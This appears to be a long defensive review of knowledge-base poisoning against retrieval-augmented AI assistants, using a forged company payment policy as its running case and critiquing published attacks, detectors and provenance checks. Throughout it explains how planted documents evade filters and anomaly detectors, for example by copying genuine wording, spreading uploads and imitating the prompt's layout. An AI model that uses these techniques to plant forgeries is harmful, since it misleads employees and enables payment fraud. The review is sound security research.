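Some filters look for odd wording instead of contradictions. They discard passages with unusually high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. PURPOSE's documents had an average perplexity of 22.6, compared with 17.8 for AuthChain, 37.3 for PoisonedRAG and 42.4 for PARADOX. PURPOSE's texts were therefore more fluent than those of two other attacks, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would pass as genuine, because it didn't include genuine passages. Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which a perplexity filter had no effect on CorruptRAG. Such a filter would also be of little use against a forged policy, since an attacker can copy most of the wording from version 3.

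Wang and colleagues also scored how strongly each planted document conflicted with the known facts, from 0 to 3. PURPOSE's documents averaged 1.1–1.3, depending on the question set, and PoisonedRAG's averaged 2.6–2.9. But the scale assigns a 1 to any "coherent update", so PURPOSE's low scores confirm that its documents read like updates. They don't establish that the attack succeeded because it reduced conflict.

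The ablation is more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues built up the planted document in stages and tested each stage on Natural Questions with DeepSeek-V3.2. Each row of the table builds on the row above, and the fourth row adds two features at once.

| Planted document | Plain pipeline | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False answer alone | 67% | 19% | 68% | 49% |
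| With an invented event | 69% | 34% | 62% | 52% |
| With an event that fits the known facts | 73% | 34% | 65% | 64% |
| With the final layout and unnamed authorities | 81% | 54% | 79% | 56% |
| With named authorities | 82% | 61% | 80% | 64% |

The central idea of PURPOSE is to make the event fit the known facts, but this added only about five points on average, and nothing under AstuteRAG, where agreement with the model's memory should matter most. The largest average gain, about 8.5 points, came with the final layout, which puts the false answer in the first and last sentences. Each cell has 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

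Naming authorities added one to eight points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that authority isn't the main reason the attack works. The ablation can't support this conclusion, because the preceding version already described authorities without naming them, so the last step measures only the effect of adding names. An earlier step introduced the unnamed authorities and the layout together, so their effects can't be separated. For FIN-12, this leaves open how much an approval line adds to a claimed update.

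Adding known facts doesn't strengthen every attack. When Wang and colleagues added the same facts to AuthChain, its success rate fell from 12% to 7% under AstuteRAG and from 52% to 28% under FaithfulRAG.

### Searching more and reading more

Korn used GPT-5-mini throughout and changed the system around it. Besides the plain pipeline and the system that could run several searches, he tested MADAM-RAG and a recursive language model, which writes code to search a large body of text and calls itself on selected parts. The recursive model received every passage from the articles that an initial search found, typically about 2,600 passages.

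The table compares a plainly written false passage with the rewritten variant of CorruptRAG. The success rates cover only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and for which the planted text reached the system.

| System | Accuracy without attack | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain pipeline | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Several searches | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
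| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Running more searches helped considerably, but text that discredited other sources still had an advantage. On questions where both planted texts reached the system, CorruptRAG's text succeeded about 30 points more often than the plain false passage, close to the 32-point difference in the plain pipeline. Part of this difference may come from the copy of the question at the start of CorruptRAG's text. Phrases such as "outdated" or "latest data" were repeated in 63% of the searching system's wrong answers, compared with 34% of the plain pipeline's.

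Korn can't say why the recursive language model did best. It may reason better about contradictions, or the planted document may have mattered less among 2,600 passages than among ten. If the amount of evidence is the reason, the result wouldn't carry over to FIN-12, because a company may have only a handful of documents about payment signatures, and repeated searches would return the same ones. Korn also found that questions with short factual answers tended to be vulnerable in all four systems, and a payment limit is a short factual answer.

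The nearly 50% success rate against MADAM-RAG overstates how often it gave the false answer. Before the results were limited to questions it had answered correctly, CorruptRAG's success rate was 51.9%, or about 478 of 921 responses, but only 14 responses favoured the false answer. Most of the rest must have been hedged answers that presented both values, even though Korn's rule was meant to count only cases where the system was fooled. Under this attack, MADAM-RAG hedged in 52.2% of its responses. An employee who asked about the $6,000 invoice would probably receive both limits.

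Korn's version of MADAM-RAG also failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions when nothing was planted. Its agents read each other's full responses, while agents in the published design read the aggregator's summary, and this difference may have made agreement harder. But MADAM-RAG did even worse on clean data with GPT-5.2 in the PURPOSE tests, so the problem isn't confined to Korn's version.

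### Can text alone expose a false update?

The planted version 4 and its genuine twin suggest a general limit on conflict resolution. The argument has three premises:

1. A method that works on text alone computes its answer from the question, the retrieved passages and what the model learned in training.
2. For some genuine updates, an attacker can plant the same text in a knowledge base where everything else is the same.
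3. The right answer differs between the two cases.

If all three are true, no such method can reliably answer correctly in both cases. AstuteRAG's memory passages, MADAM-RAG's debate and RobustRAG's vote don't change this, because they all start from the same input.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, since real forgeries may differ from real updates in ways a model can detect. The argument can allow for this. Let D be the total variation distance between the inputs in the two cases, which is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if a perfect detector could always tell them apart. If c_planted and c_genuine are the shares of correct answers in the two cases, then

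c_planted + c_genuine ≤ 1 + D

When D is 0, this limit is the same one that applied to the planted version 4 and its twin. If forgeries are clumsy enough to make D equal to 0.3, a method that correctly judges 90% of planted updates can correctly judge at most 40% of genuine ones. Detecting small flaws in forged documents therefore helps, but a method can do well on both planted and genuine updates only if D is large.

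Checking whether an update is plausible works to some extent on public knowledge, and may be why GPT-5.2 with AstuteRAG rejected most of PURPOSE's invented events. It is less useful for company rules, because they change by decision and many different limits would be reasonable. An attacker who wants a $6,000 invoice to go through on one signature could claim a new limit of $6,500, which would look less suspicious than $10,000. A model that rejects surprising changes would also reject genuine ones, such as a sudden cut in the limit after a fraud.

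Another objection is that a real change leaves traces, such as an announcement or a revised handbook, so a lone document should arouse suspicion. Suppose 60% of genuine updates have a second document to support them within a week, and planted updates never do. If 5% of contradictory updates are planted, the probability that an unsupported one is planted is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 11.6%

The missing document roughly doubles the chance that an update is fake, but about 88% of unsupported updates are still genuine. Its absence is also weakest as evidence on the first day, when even a real change has had little time to appear in other documents. An attacker could also plant the announcement. Corroboration is much stronger if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't write to, such as a version record kept outside the documents, but checking that record requires more than the documents'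 text.

A system could also report both limits and ask for confirmation, since the inequality bounds how often a method is right but doesn't force it to give a wrong answer. This is probably the best response from text alone when a mistake would be expensive. But if 5% of contradictory updates are planted, 19 out of 20 of these requests concern a genuine update, and employees may start to confirm the new limit without checking. The request also has to go to someone who knows what the CFO decided, and that person's answer comes from outside the retrieved documents.

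## Tests on company and policy documents

Almost all the success rates so far come from questions about public facts. Even the broad benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues uses five standard question-answering datasets. Internal policies differ from public facts in ways that mostly help an attacker.

The model has never seen the policy, FIN-12, before. According to Lawrence Technological University's summary of the field, a model's strong memory of the truth overrides the text it retrieves, but here the model has no memory of FIN-12 to protect it from a false version. It also has no outdated memory of the policy to prefer over a genuine update, which is a small benefit for the defender.

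Few company documents cover each rule. Sediqin (2026), in *GVD*, tested a version-tracking system on 120 enterprise documents and sorted them into 59 families of related versions, or about two documents per family. A planted policy may therefore compete with only one or two genuine documents, and it will almost certainly reach the prompt. On the other hand, the person in charge of payments can read everything the company has written about signatures and might notice a second FIN-12, whereas nobody could check 2.7 million Wikipedia passages this way.

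Companies also revise their rules often, which makes a false update believable. But unlike trivia, company rules usually have someone who decides on revisions, so there is someone to ask whether an update is real.

Genuine updates made during routine revision can also rank low in retrieval. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asks whether a vulnerability in a software library is still unpatched. The note announcing the fix ranks 420th among 2,300 documents because it is worded as a release announcement, while the question is about a vulnerability. A real notice withdrawing FIN-12 version 3 could fail to reach the prompt for the same reason, whereas an attacker can write the planted text to match the question.

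These differences probably make policies easier to attack than trivia. Two studies tested such documents directly, but both are too small to show how much easier.

### A false correction to a company's accounts

In March 2026, Amine Raji ran the test closest to the FIN-12 case. Raji runs an independent AI security advisory in Sweden, according to his biography for the AGNTCon + MCPCon conference. He published the test on his own website, without peer review, and answered questions about it as aminerj in the Hacker News thread *Document poisoning in RAG systems*.

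Raji used a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, that runs on an ordinary computer. The knowledge base had five genuine documents, including a plain financial summary with a figure of $24.7 million. He added three documents that gave the figure as $8.3 million, described the genuine figure as a known error, and included phrases such as "CFO-approved correction" and "board-verified restatement".

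The attack succeeded 95% of the time, although the genuine document was also in the prompt. According to Raji, the model was given three sources at once, one with the true figure. If he means three passages, the other two were planted.

The planted documents combined an authority claim, a claim to correct the record, and repetition, so the result doesn't show which of these influenced the model's answer. The genuine document was also unusually easy to override because it had no signs of authority, while FIN-12 version 3 would have its own approval line.

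A forum reader objected that a person who knew nothing about the documents' history would make the same mistake. Raji agreed that the trick is much older than language models, but thought that a human reading all eight documents would probably notice the inconsistency and ask somebody. This seems a fair criticism of the system, because the model could have reported that the documents disagreed, even though it had no way to establish the true figure from them.

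Raji also notes that a collection of only five documents is the best case for an attacker, and expects that a larger one would require proportionally more planted documents. Other results suggest that this is too cautious. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a store of millions, and these took nearly all the retrieved places. The description of *semantic-chameleon*, another self-published project, copied on Ecosyste.ms, reports a test on a production store of 156,777 documents. Generic planted text never reached the prompt, but text adapted to that store ranked first every time. Success depends on how many genuine documents cover the same subject, and for one payment rule this number may be small even in a huge company.

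### Five defences

Raji tested five defences separately and then together.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 95% |
| Cleaning documents on arrival | No effect |
| Prompt hardening | 85% |
| Embedding anomaly detection | 20% |
| All five | 10% |

The table omits two defences, access controls and output monitoring. *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, daily.dev's summary of Raji's article, reports that anomaly detection far outperformed both, but gives no separate rate for either.

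Cleaning usually means removing hidden text or embedded commands. The planted documents apparently contained neither, which would explain why cleaning had no effect. Prompt hardening, which adds instructions about how the model should treat retrieved text, had a weak effect. Raji attributes this to the model receiving instructions and documents in the same stream and having only learned tendencies to keep them apart. Anomaly detection checks a document when it enters the knowledge base, using the vectors that the system already computes for retrieval. On its own, it outperformed the combination of the three defences that act when the model writes its answer.

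All of Raji's rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per condition. If so, the attack succeeded 19 times with no defence and 17 times with prompt hardening, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between anomaly detection alone (four successes) and all five defences (two) could also be chance. Only the drop from 19 successes with no defence to four with anomaly detection alone would be clear.

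The main weakness is that the test apparently repeats one question with one set of planted documents, and more runs wouldn't fix that. Raji set the model's temperature to 0.1, so its answers varied little from run to run. The 95% therefore measures how reliably one forgery fooled one model, not how often forged company documents succeed. The 20% shows only that the detector worked well against this group of three.

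### Sixty rules for guarding gates

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, July 2026) studies a knowledge base that consists entirely of rules. In the simulation, drones and ground robots guard five gates. The knowledge base has 20 rules about workflow, 20 rules of engagement, and 20 rules about what the machines can do. When an operator gives a command, the system retrieves the three rules most similar to it, and Llama 3.2 uses them to assign the machines to tasks.

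The attacker can add rules but can't change existing ones. He knows which embedding model the system uses and how it categorises its rules, but not what the operator will ask. To cover every possibility, he aims for the average of the likely commands,

ē = (1/|Q|) Σ φ(q)

where Q is the set of commands and φ(q) is the vector of command q. A rule whose vector is close to ē will be fairly similar to every command. Solanki and colleagues achieved this by packing each planted rule with words common to many commands, such as the names of the machines and words for gates and checkpoints. The rules order all the machines to one gate, which would leave the others unguarded.

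A single planted rule among 60 genuine ones reached the prompt for 17 of 20 test commands (85%). A rule picked at random would reach it about 5% of the time, since the prompt had room for three of the 61 rules. With five planted rules, planted text filled an average of 2.65 of the three places, so adding more made little difference.

The comparison with a random rule makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is, since some genuine rules are also very general. In one of the study's examples, a rule about responding quickly to all commands ranked first for a command about an unknown vehicle. Solanki and colleagues don't report how often the most general genuine rules were retrieved.

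Solanki and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever a planted rule was in the prompt, whatever the model then did. Their measure therefore doesn't support their description of the result as corrupting the system's decisions. It tests only the retrieval condition from *PoisonedRAG*. The generation condition can still fail, as it nearly always did for planted texts that only repeated the question. In another of Solanki and colleagues' examples, the prompt contained both the planted rule and a genuine one that required at least one machine at every gate. They don't report which rule Llama 3.2 followed.

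For FIN-12, the retrieval result adds little, since a forged payment policy only has to appear when somebody asks about payments.

### A perfect score on familiar rules

Solanki and colleagues also built a defence from two detectors. One is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the vectors of known genuine rules and flags everything outside it. The other uses the three categories. For a rule r and a category c, let d(r, c) be the cosine distance from r to the nearest rule in c. Then

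spread(r) = max d(r, c) − min d(r, c)

with the maximum and minimum taken over the three categories. A normal rule should be close to its own category and far from the others, so its spread should be large. The planted rules mix vocabulary from all three categories and are about equally far from each, so theirs should be small. The detector flags a spread below 0.17.

If either detector flags a rule, the system permanently deletes it and checks the next, until it has three unflagged rules from the ten most similar. Together, the two detectors caught all 24 planted rules and flagged none of the 60 genuine ones. Among the other methods, K-means and Isolation Forest each caught 13 of the 24, and two methods based on vector density caught none.

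This result is much less impressive than it looks, because the 60 genuine rules in the test were the same 60 that the detectors had learned from. An SVM of this kind measures the similarity of two vectors x and y as

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

and the study sets γ to 0.1. It also rescales each of the 768 numbers in a vector to have a variance of one. The average squared distance between two rules is then about 2 × 768 = 1,536, so their typical similarity is e^−154, or roughly 10^−67. Even a close rewording, with only 5% of that squared distance, would have a similarity below 0.001. With these settings, the SVM has effectively memorised the 60 rules, and it would flag almost any other text. It catches every planted rule because every planted rule is new, and it would probably catch every genuine new rule as well.

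The category detector has a similar problem. The formula doesn't exclude the rule being checked, so a rule that is already in the knowledge base has a distance of zero to its own category. Suppose a genuine new rule has distances of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.26 to the nearest rules in the three categories. Its spread is 0.14, and the detector flags it. If the same rule had been in the knowledge base when the detector was set up, its smallest distance would be zero and its spread 0.26, so it would pass.

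The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The SVM alone flagged one genuine rule, while the combination flagged none. But the combination flags whatever either detector flags, so it can't produce fewer false alarms than either one alone. The SVM tested alone must therefore have had different settings.

The test that matters for FIN-12 would be to add genuine new rules after training and count how many the detectors reject. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is trained only once and may need retraining when rules change. They also leave for future work attacks in which the planted rules use the vocabulary of a single category. A forged payment policy would be such an attack, since it would read like the other payment policies.

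### Why one forged revision doesn't stand out

An anomaly detector of this type measures only where a document's vector sits relative to other vectors, not whether the document is true or authorised. Different detectors flag different patterns, and legitimate documents can produce any of them.

| Pattern | Planted example | Honest example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several new texts close together | Raji's three corrections | A new policy with its memo and FAQ page |
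| A text far from all known ones | A passage on an unrelated subject | The first policy on a new subject |
| A text similar to unrelated questions | Solanki and colleagues' planted rule | A general code of conduct |
| A text very close to an existing one | The forged version 4 | The genuine version 4 |

Raji's attack was easy to detect for the reason in the first row. As he describes it, several documents arrived at the same time, had very similar vectors and referred to each other. An attacker could avoid the first of these signs by spreading the uploads over several weeks, and all of them by planting only one document. CorruptRAG showed that one document is often enough, at least on trivia questions.

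The third row describes what engineers call a hub, a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of an unusually large number of questions. Cisco's *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* describes detectors that score how much more often than normal a document appears in this way, and across how many unrelated topics. It cites research in which one crafted document was the top result for over 84% of test questions. A detector like this might well have found Solanki and colleagues' planted rule, but it would not be expected to flag a forged FIN-12 that appears only for questions about payments.

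*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation Within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* presents a detector based on a pattern in how the vectors of planted documents deviate from those of the questions they target. The study found this pattern across 225 combinations of document store, retriever, question and planted information in medicine. But the attackers wrote each document for a question they had chosen. Someone who copies version 3 and changes one number keeps most of the finance department's wording, so the pattern may not appear in the copy.

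The fourth row is the hardest case. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a deployed system that answers questions about official rules. Its designers found that successive versions of a rule were often nearly identical in wording, and concluded that no fixed similarity margin could separate the document that governs a question from one that is only worded like it. But the software fix that ranked 420th shows that a real update can look nothing like the document it replaces. Genuine updates range from near-copies to texts with a different vocabulary, so a detector that flags either extreme will flag some genuine updates.

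A reader of Raji's test, posting as nzach, made the related objection that closeness alone isn't suspicious, because genuine collections contain a lot of overlap, for example when one person repeats the same opinion in many interviews. Company documents overlap too. *Policy Central* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing police policies, found the same rule about notifying a commander in the procedures of two units. It also found a real contradiction, with one section requiring two hours of refresher training a year and another requiring four. The reader also worried that comparing each new passage with all the old ones would become too slow, but this is less of a problem because vector indexes are designed to find close neighbours quickly.

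If the forged version 4 and its genuine counterpart have identical text, they also have identical vectors, so any detector that uses only the vectors gives both the same score. They could arrive at different times, but a single upload on an ordinary day wouldn't look unusual for either document.

### Ten false alarms for each real one

Suppose a company adds 200 genuine replacement notices to its knowledge base in a year, and an attacker plants one. A detector catches 80% of planted notices and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. On average, it then raises 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms and 0.8 true ones. The probability that a flagged notice is planted is

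0.8 / (0.8 + 10) ≈ 7.4%

so about 13 of every 14 alarms would be false, despite a detector that sounds accurate. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.4% and still catch 80% of the planted notices.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Checking 11 notices a year with the finance department takes little work, and a fraudulent payment would be far more costly, so the detector could be worth having. Automatically deleting flagged documents, as Solanki and colleagues' system does, would remove ten genuine policies a year, and the detector would still miss the planted one a fifth of the time. The assistant would then give employees withdrawn rules, the kind of error the detector was meant to prevent.

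The 80% figure is also optimistic for FIN-12. It is close to the reduction that Raji measured, but his detector had three documents to find. A text-based detector can't distinguish a forgery from a genuine notice with identical text, so it would catch such forgeries only at its false alarm rate of 5%, or 0.05 forgeries for every ten false alarms.

A stricter rule would stop every document that contradicts an existing one. The security company Forcepoint has proposed something similar for the long-term memory of AI assistants. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the assistant would hold a contradictory new item until the user confirms it, and would treat payment instructions as especially risky. Applied to policies, this rule would catch the forged version 4. But somebody would also have to confirm almost all of the 200 genuine notices,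 because a company rarely replaces a policy without changing something in it.

### Incidents and newer models

As of October 2026, no public report appears to describe a planted company policy misleading an assistant in real use. The published cases are either demonstrations or attacks on other targets.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin presented ConfusedPilot, one of the earlier demonstrations, in August 2024. According to Dark Reading's *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems* (2024), anyone who could save a document where Microsoft 365 Copilot indexed it could influence Copilot's answers, and the effect could last for a while after someone deleted the document. The planted documents contained strings that acted as instructions, so the attack was closer to prompt injection than to a forged policy.

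According to Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, Microsoft's security team reported in February 2026 that it had found more than 50 real attempts at a different kind of manipulation, made by 31 companies within 60 days. The companies hid an instruction in something like a "Summarize with AI" button, so that the user's assistant would remember a company as a good supplier and recommend it later. These attempts show that businesses will manipulate assistants when they can profit from it, but they targeted the memory of individual users' assistants and were meant to sell products.

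IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports Forcepoint's warning that planted memories could include fake internal procedures and approval chains, and could come from knowledge-base articles. Forcepoint's own demonstration used a fake travel booking service. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely and that most examples come from researchers.

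The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that nobody has tried this with company policies. When an assistant quotes a forged limit, the mistake looks the same as one caused by a forgotten draft or an old file, and most companies would probably delete the document without investigating who wrote it. Raji considers the ordinary decay of document collections a more common risk than attacks.

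Tests on the newest models have a similar gap. The closest is *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which tested AI security agents built on two generations of three frontier model families, using 11 hacking exercises and 11 real software vulnerabilities. The paper describes planted guidance as especially dangerous for newly discovered vulnerabilities, because there may be no reliable information yet to contradict it. The same problem applies to a policy that changed this morning. However, a security agent can often test a technical claim by running code, and an assistant can't test a payment limit that way.

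Tests on public facts don't show how newer models would handle a forged policy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier single-document attacks may be less effective against modern models, but CorruptRAG still succeeded on most questions against GPT-5.5. Raji hasn't tested a model that reasons before it answers, but he suspects that one might notice the conflict between $24.7 million and $8.3 million before giving a figure.

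## Provenance records that the document's author cannot write

The planted version 4 and its genuine counterpart have the same text, so a system can tell them apart only with information from outside the text. Provenance metadata, which is data on where a document came from, who submitted it and when, can supply that information. Data counts as provenance only if the system records it, and you can't tell from a field's label whether it did. Suppose a knowledge base has an "author" field. If the indexing software copies it from the file's properties, anyone can type the CFO's name there before uploading the file. If the software takes it from the login session, the field contains the name of the account that uploaded the file, and a contractor would need the CFO's password to put her name there.

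EZCollegeApp, an assistant for college applicants, labels every chunk of text during ingestion as official website, curated FAQ or community forum, according to *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026). If the software sets the label by where it fetched the text, someone who posts on the forum can't get the post labeled as an official page by calling it official.

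The earlier limit on correct answers, 1 + D, shows roughly how much such a record could help. Suppose 95% of genuine updates have a matching approval record, and 2% of planted ones do because the attacker got into an approver's account. If the texts are identical, D is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, so the shares of correct answers on genuine and planted updates can add up to 1.93, compared with 1 without the record. A system that follows the new version only when the record exists reaches this limit, with 95% right on genuine updates and 98% on planted ones.

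### Text that imitates another record

Correct metadata in the database doesn't help if the model can't distinguish it from the document's text. *False RAG Entry Injection*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's public catalogue of security techniques, describes an attacker who hides a false document inside an ordinary one. The model mistakes part of the retrieved text for a separate search result, which may have its own title, author and creation date. Because the false document is inside a regular database entry, monitoring tools can miss it and nobody can delete it directly.

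The forged discussion threads in Ask Astro worked this way. In the FIN-12 case, a contractor could upload meeting notes containing text that imitates the prompt's document layout, followed by "FIN-12 version 4" and a line naming the CFO's office as the submitter. The database would have one record, for the contractor's meeting notes, but the prompt would appear to contain two documents.

Software should therefore use the database record to decide what to trust before it builds the prompt. It can also put a random marker around each passage and change the marker with every request, so that an uploader can't copy it in advance. The model might still ignore the marker, so software shouldn't rely on it alone.

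### What each mechanism can establish

A content hash is a short value that software computes from a file. Changing $1,000 to $10,000 in the file produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function, it is practically impossible to find another text with the same hash. A digital signature also uses a secret key, and it lets anyone check that the key's holder signed that exact text. Software can add entries to an append-only log but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

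| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticated submission | Which account uploaded the file | Who was using the account, and who wrote the text |
| Content hash | The file is identical to one hashed earlier | Whether the earlier file was genuine |
| Digital signature | Somebody with the key signed this text | Whether that person had the power to approve it |
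| Append-only log | Which events the system recorded, and in what order | Whether the entries were true |
| Approval record in a system of record | An approver's account approved this text | Whether the approver had the power, and whether the text is right |

Whether a document is unaltered, whether its named author wrote it, whether that author has the power to approve, and whether its content is true are four separate questions. For example, the sales director's memo could be unaltered and written by the sales director even if the director has no power to approve.

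An existing scheme called VectorPin signs each document's vector together with its text, so that later changes to either can be detected. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) examines an attacker who attaches a malicious vector to harmless text before the pair is signed. This attacker is either the signer or somebody whose work the signer signs without checking. The signature is valid because it only guarantees that nobody changed the pair afterwards. A reviewer who reads the text would find nothing wrong, but the system may retrieve it for the wrong questions.

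### Checking version 4's approval

Suppose the planted version 4 arrives with its line about the CFO. A check against the company's approval records could go like this:

1. Software extracts the document number, the version and the claimed approver.
2. It looks up FIN-12 version 4 in the system of record.
3. It compares the hash in the approval record with the hash of the uploaded file.
4. It confirms that the approver had the power to set payment limits on the date of approval.

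The first step must cover every document that sets a payment rule, including those without an approval line, or an attacker could avoid the check by leaving the line out. In the second step, the software has to use its own address for the system of record, because a link in the document could lead to a page the attacker made.

The hash comparison catches a forged document that claims a real approval given to a different file. If the CFO approved a version 4 with a limit of $2,000, a planted version 4 with a limit of $10,000 would pass the lookup and fail only the hash comparison. But saving the approved file in another format also changes its hash, so a PDF copy made by an honest employee would fail too. The simplest fix is for the software to copy approved files directly from the system of record into the knowledge base, which makes most of the check unnecessary for those files.

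The fourth step needs a list of who may decide what, with dates and amounts. The sales director's memo would fail at this step. Many companies probably have such a list for payments, but software may not be able to read it.

If the hashes differ, something is wrong with the file, though it may be only a format change. If there is no approval record at all, the meaning depends on how complete the records are. Suppose again that 5% of contradictory updates are planted, and that planted ones never have a record. If half of the genuine updates have one, the probability that an update without a record is planted is

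0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.50) ≈ 9.5%

If 99% of genuine updates have a recorded approval, the chance that an update without one is forged rises to 84%. The chance is lower when records are patchy, so a company with patchy records would be wrong to treat a missing approval as proof of forgery. If version 4 of a payment limit has no recorded approval, the company could keep version 3 in force, set version 4 aside and ask the finance department, using contact details from the staff directory and not from the document.

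No published experiment appears to have run this whole sequence against forged company policies. The available tests cover what a system can do with the result, which is to exclude the document, rank it lower or show the metadata to the model.

### Excluding documents without a record

In a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) tested exclusion on a knowledge base containing the UK government's guidance on building regulations. A manifest listed each official document with its hash. LightRAG, the software under test, answers from text chunks and from a graph of entities and relationships that it extracts from the documents. With five planted passages per question and no defence, the attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions (22%). In a separate test with invented amendment booklets, all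 18 answers repeated the false amendment notice, often alongside the correct value.

One defence removed the text chunks of every document missing from the manifest. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean data, although a variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 percentage points. Another defence checked whether the cited text supported the answer. It worked mostly by refusing to answer, which it did on 69–80% of the attacked questions, and it lowered accuracy on clean data by up to 74 points. Excluding unlisted documents reduced accuracy much less, but, as He points out, this kind of filter removes whatever isn't on the list without judging its content.

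A genuine amendment that nobody has registered would therefore be the harder test. When He left a legitimate amendment off the manifest, there was again no measurable loss, because the filter leaked. It removed the amendment's chunks, but their wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases where He could measure this. Planted text reached the model the same way. The descriptions had no provenance attached, so no filter could act on them. He recommends controlling admission before indexing, with an authenticated and logged process that also covers official amendments.

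A filter can lower accuracy by removing too many documents. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG, which groups documents by content and doesn't use provenance, on questions about invented events that the model couldn't have learned in training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. A company could expect a similar drop if it excluded every unregistered file when most of its genuine files were unregistered.

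### Ranking them lower

EZCollegeApp searches official pages first, then the FAQ, and then community posts only if neither has a good match. This keeps unofficial text available for questions the official pages don't answer. With the same search order, the assistant would match a payment question to version 3 in the official folder and never reach a forgery on the wiki.

Adding provenance to the retrieval score has a weaker effect. Suppose the score is 0.8 times similarity, plus 0.2 if the document has a matching approval record.

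| Document | Similarity | Approval record | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIN-12 version 3 | 0.86 | Yes | 0.888 |
| Planted version 4 | 0.88 | No | 0.704 |
| Travel policy | 0.45 | Yes | 0.560 |

Version 3 now ranks first, but the planted document still ranks second and enters any prompt with room for two passages. The record would need a weight of more than 30% to push the planted document below the travel policy. At that weight, a genuine payment notice without a record would also rank below the travel policy, which nearly excludes it. CorruptRAG's text often succeeded even when correct passages outnumbered it, so placing the planted document lower in the prompt may not help much.

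*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines a trust score that includes provenance with a filter for new documents and a vote among three language models. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts, the combination cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. The attackers then removed the copied question from each planted text and gave the text a plausible title. All 500 texts passed the filter, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defences and 86% without them.

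The reranking and the vote didn't make up for the failed filter. All three voting models read the same retrieved passages, so they tended to make the same mistake. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the provenance score, which Mohanty and colleagues say depends on assumptions about the provenance tags. If an uploader could choose the tag, the score would raise the planted document's rank instead of lowering it.

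### Showing the metadata to the model

In the discussion of his test, Raji, posting as aminerj, suggested putting each chunk's source system, ingestion date and author in the prompt, so that the model could use more than how authoritative each document sounds. He hadn't tested the idea, and other results are mixed.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, gave models facts with several kinds of metadata and checked which kinds appeared in the models' reasoning. The source details were a web address, an extraction date and a count of verifications. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

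| Metadata | Mentioned without instruction | Mentioned when told to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates of validity | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence score | 14% | 70% |
| Conflicts between sources | 15% | 18% |
| Source details | 0% | 3% |

Even an explicit instruction to cite the source of each claim had almost no effect. The instruction made the model use confidence scores, but its answers got worse. On questions about facts that change over time, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.19. The model sometimes preferred an outdated fact with a high confidence score to the current one. In another test, inverting every confidence score left accuracy unchanged, so the models apparently weren't reasoning about the values.

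However, a model can respond to metadata without mentioning it, as Marioriyad and colleagues found with dates. Source labels did sway the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, but those models had only the labels to help them choose between two contradictory tables. Zerhoudi and colleagues used ordinary question sets with no planted documents, where the source probably seldom decided the answer.

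Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, came closer to the FIN-12 case. They labelled documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters with web addresses ranging from an encyclopedia to a fan fiction site, and told models to ignore untrustworthy sources. When the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model repeated its claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. The models did much better when they also had a reliable document, especially the models that reason before answering. All the models could say which sources were better when asked separately.

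These models, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7, are now old. The labels may also have helped less than the results suggest, because the fan fiction and the encyclopedia article already differed in style. The models made more mistakes on pairs of real news stories, which are similar in style. If a forged policy copied version 3's style, the model would have only the label to tell them apart. If version 3 were also missing from the prompt, the label might not stop the model from using the forged policy.

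A simple trust rating may be easier for a model to use than raw details about a document's source. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rates each document as high, medium or low trust and tells the model to discount the low-trust ones. But a model that follows these ratings will also follow wrong ones, so it matters who computes them and from what information.

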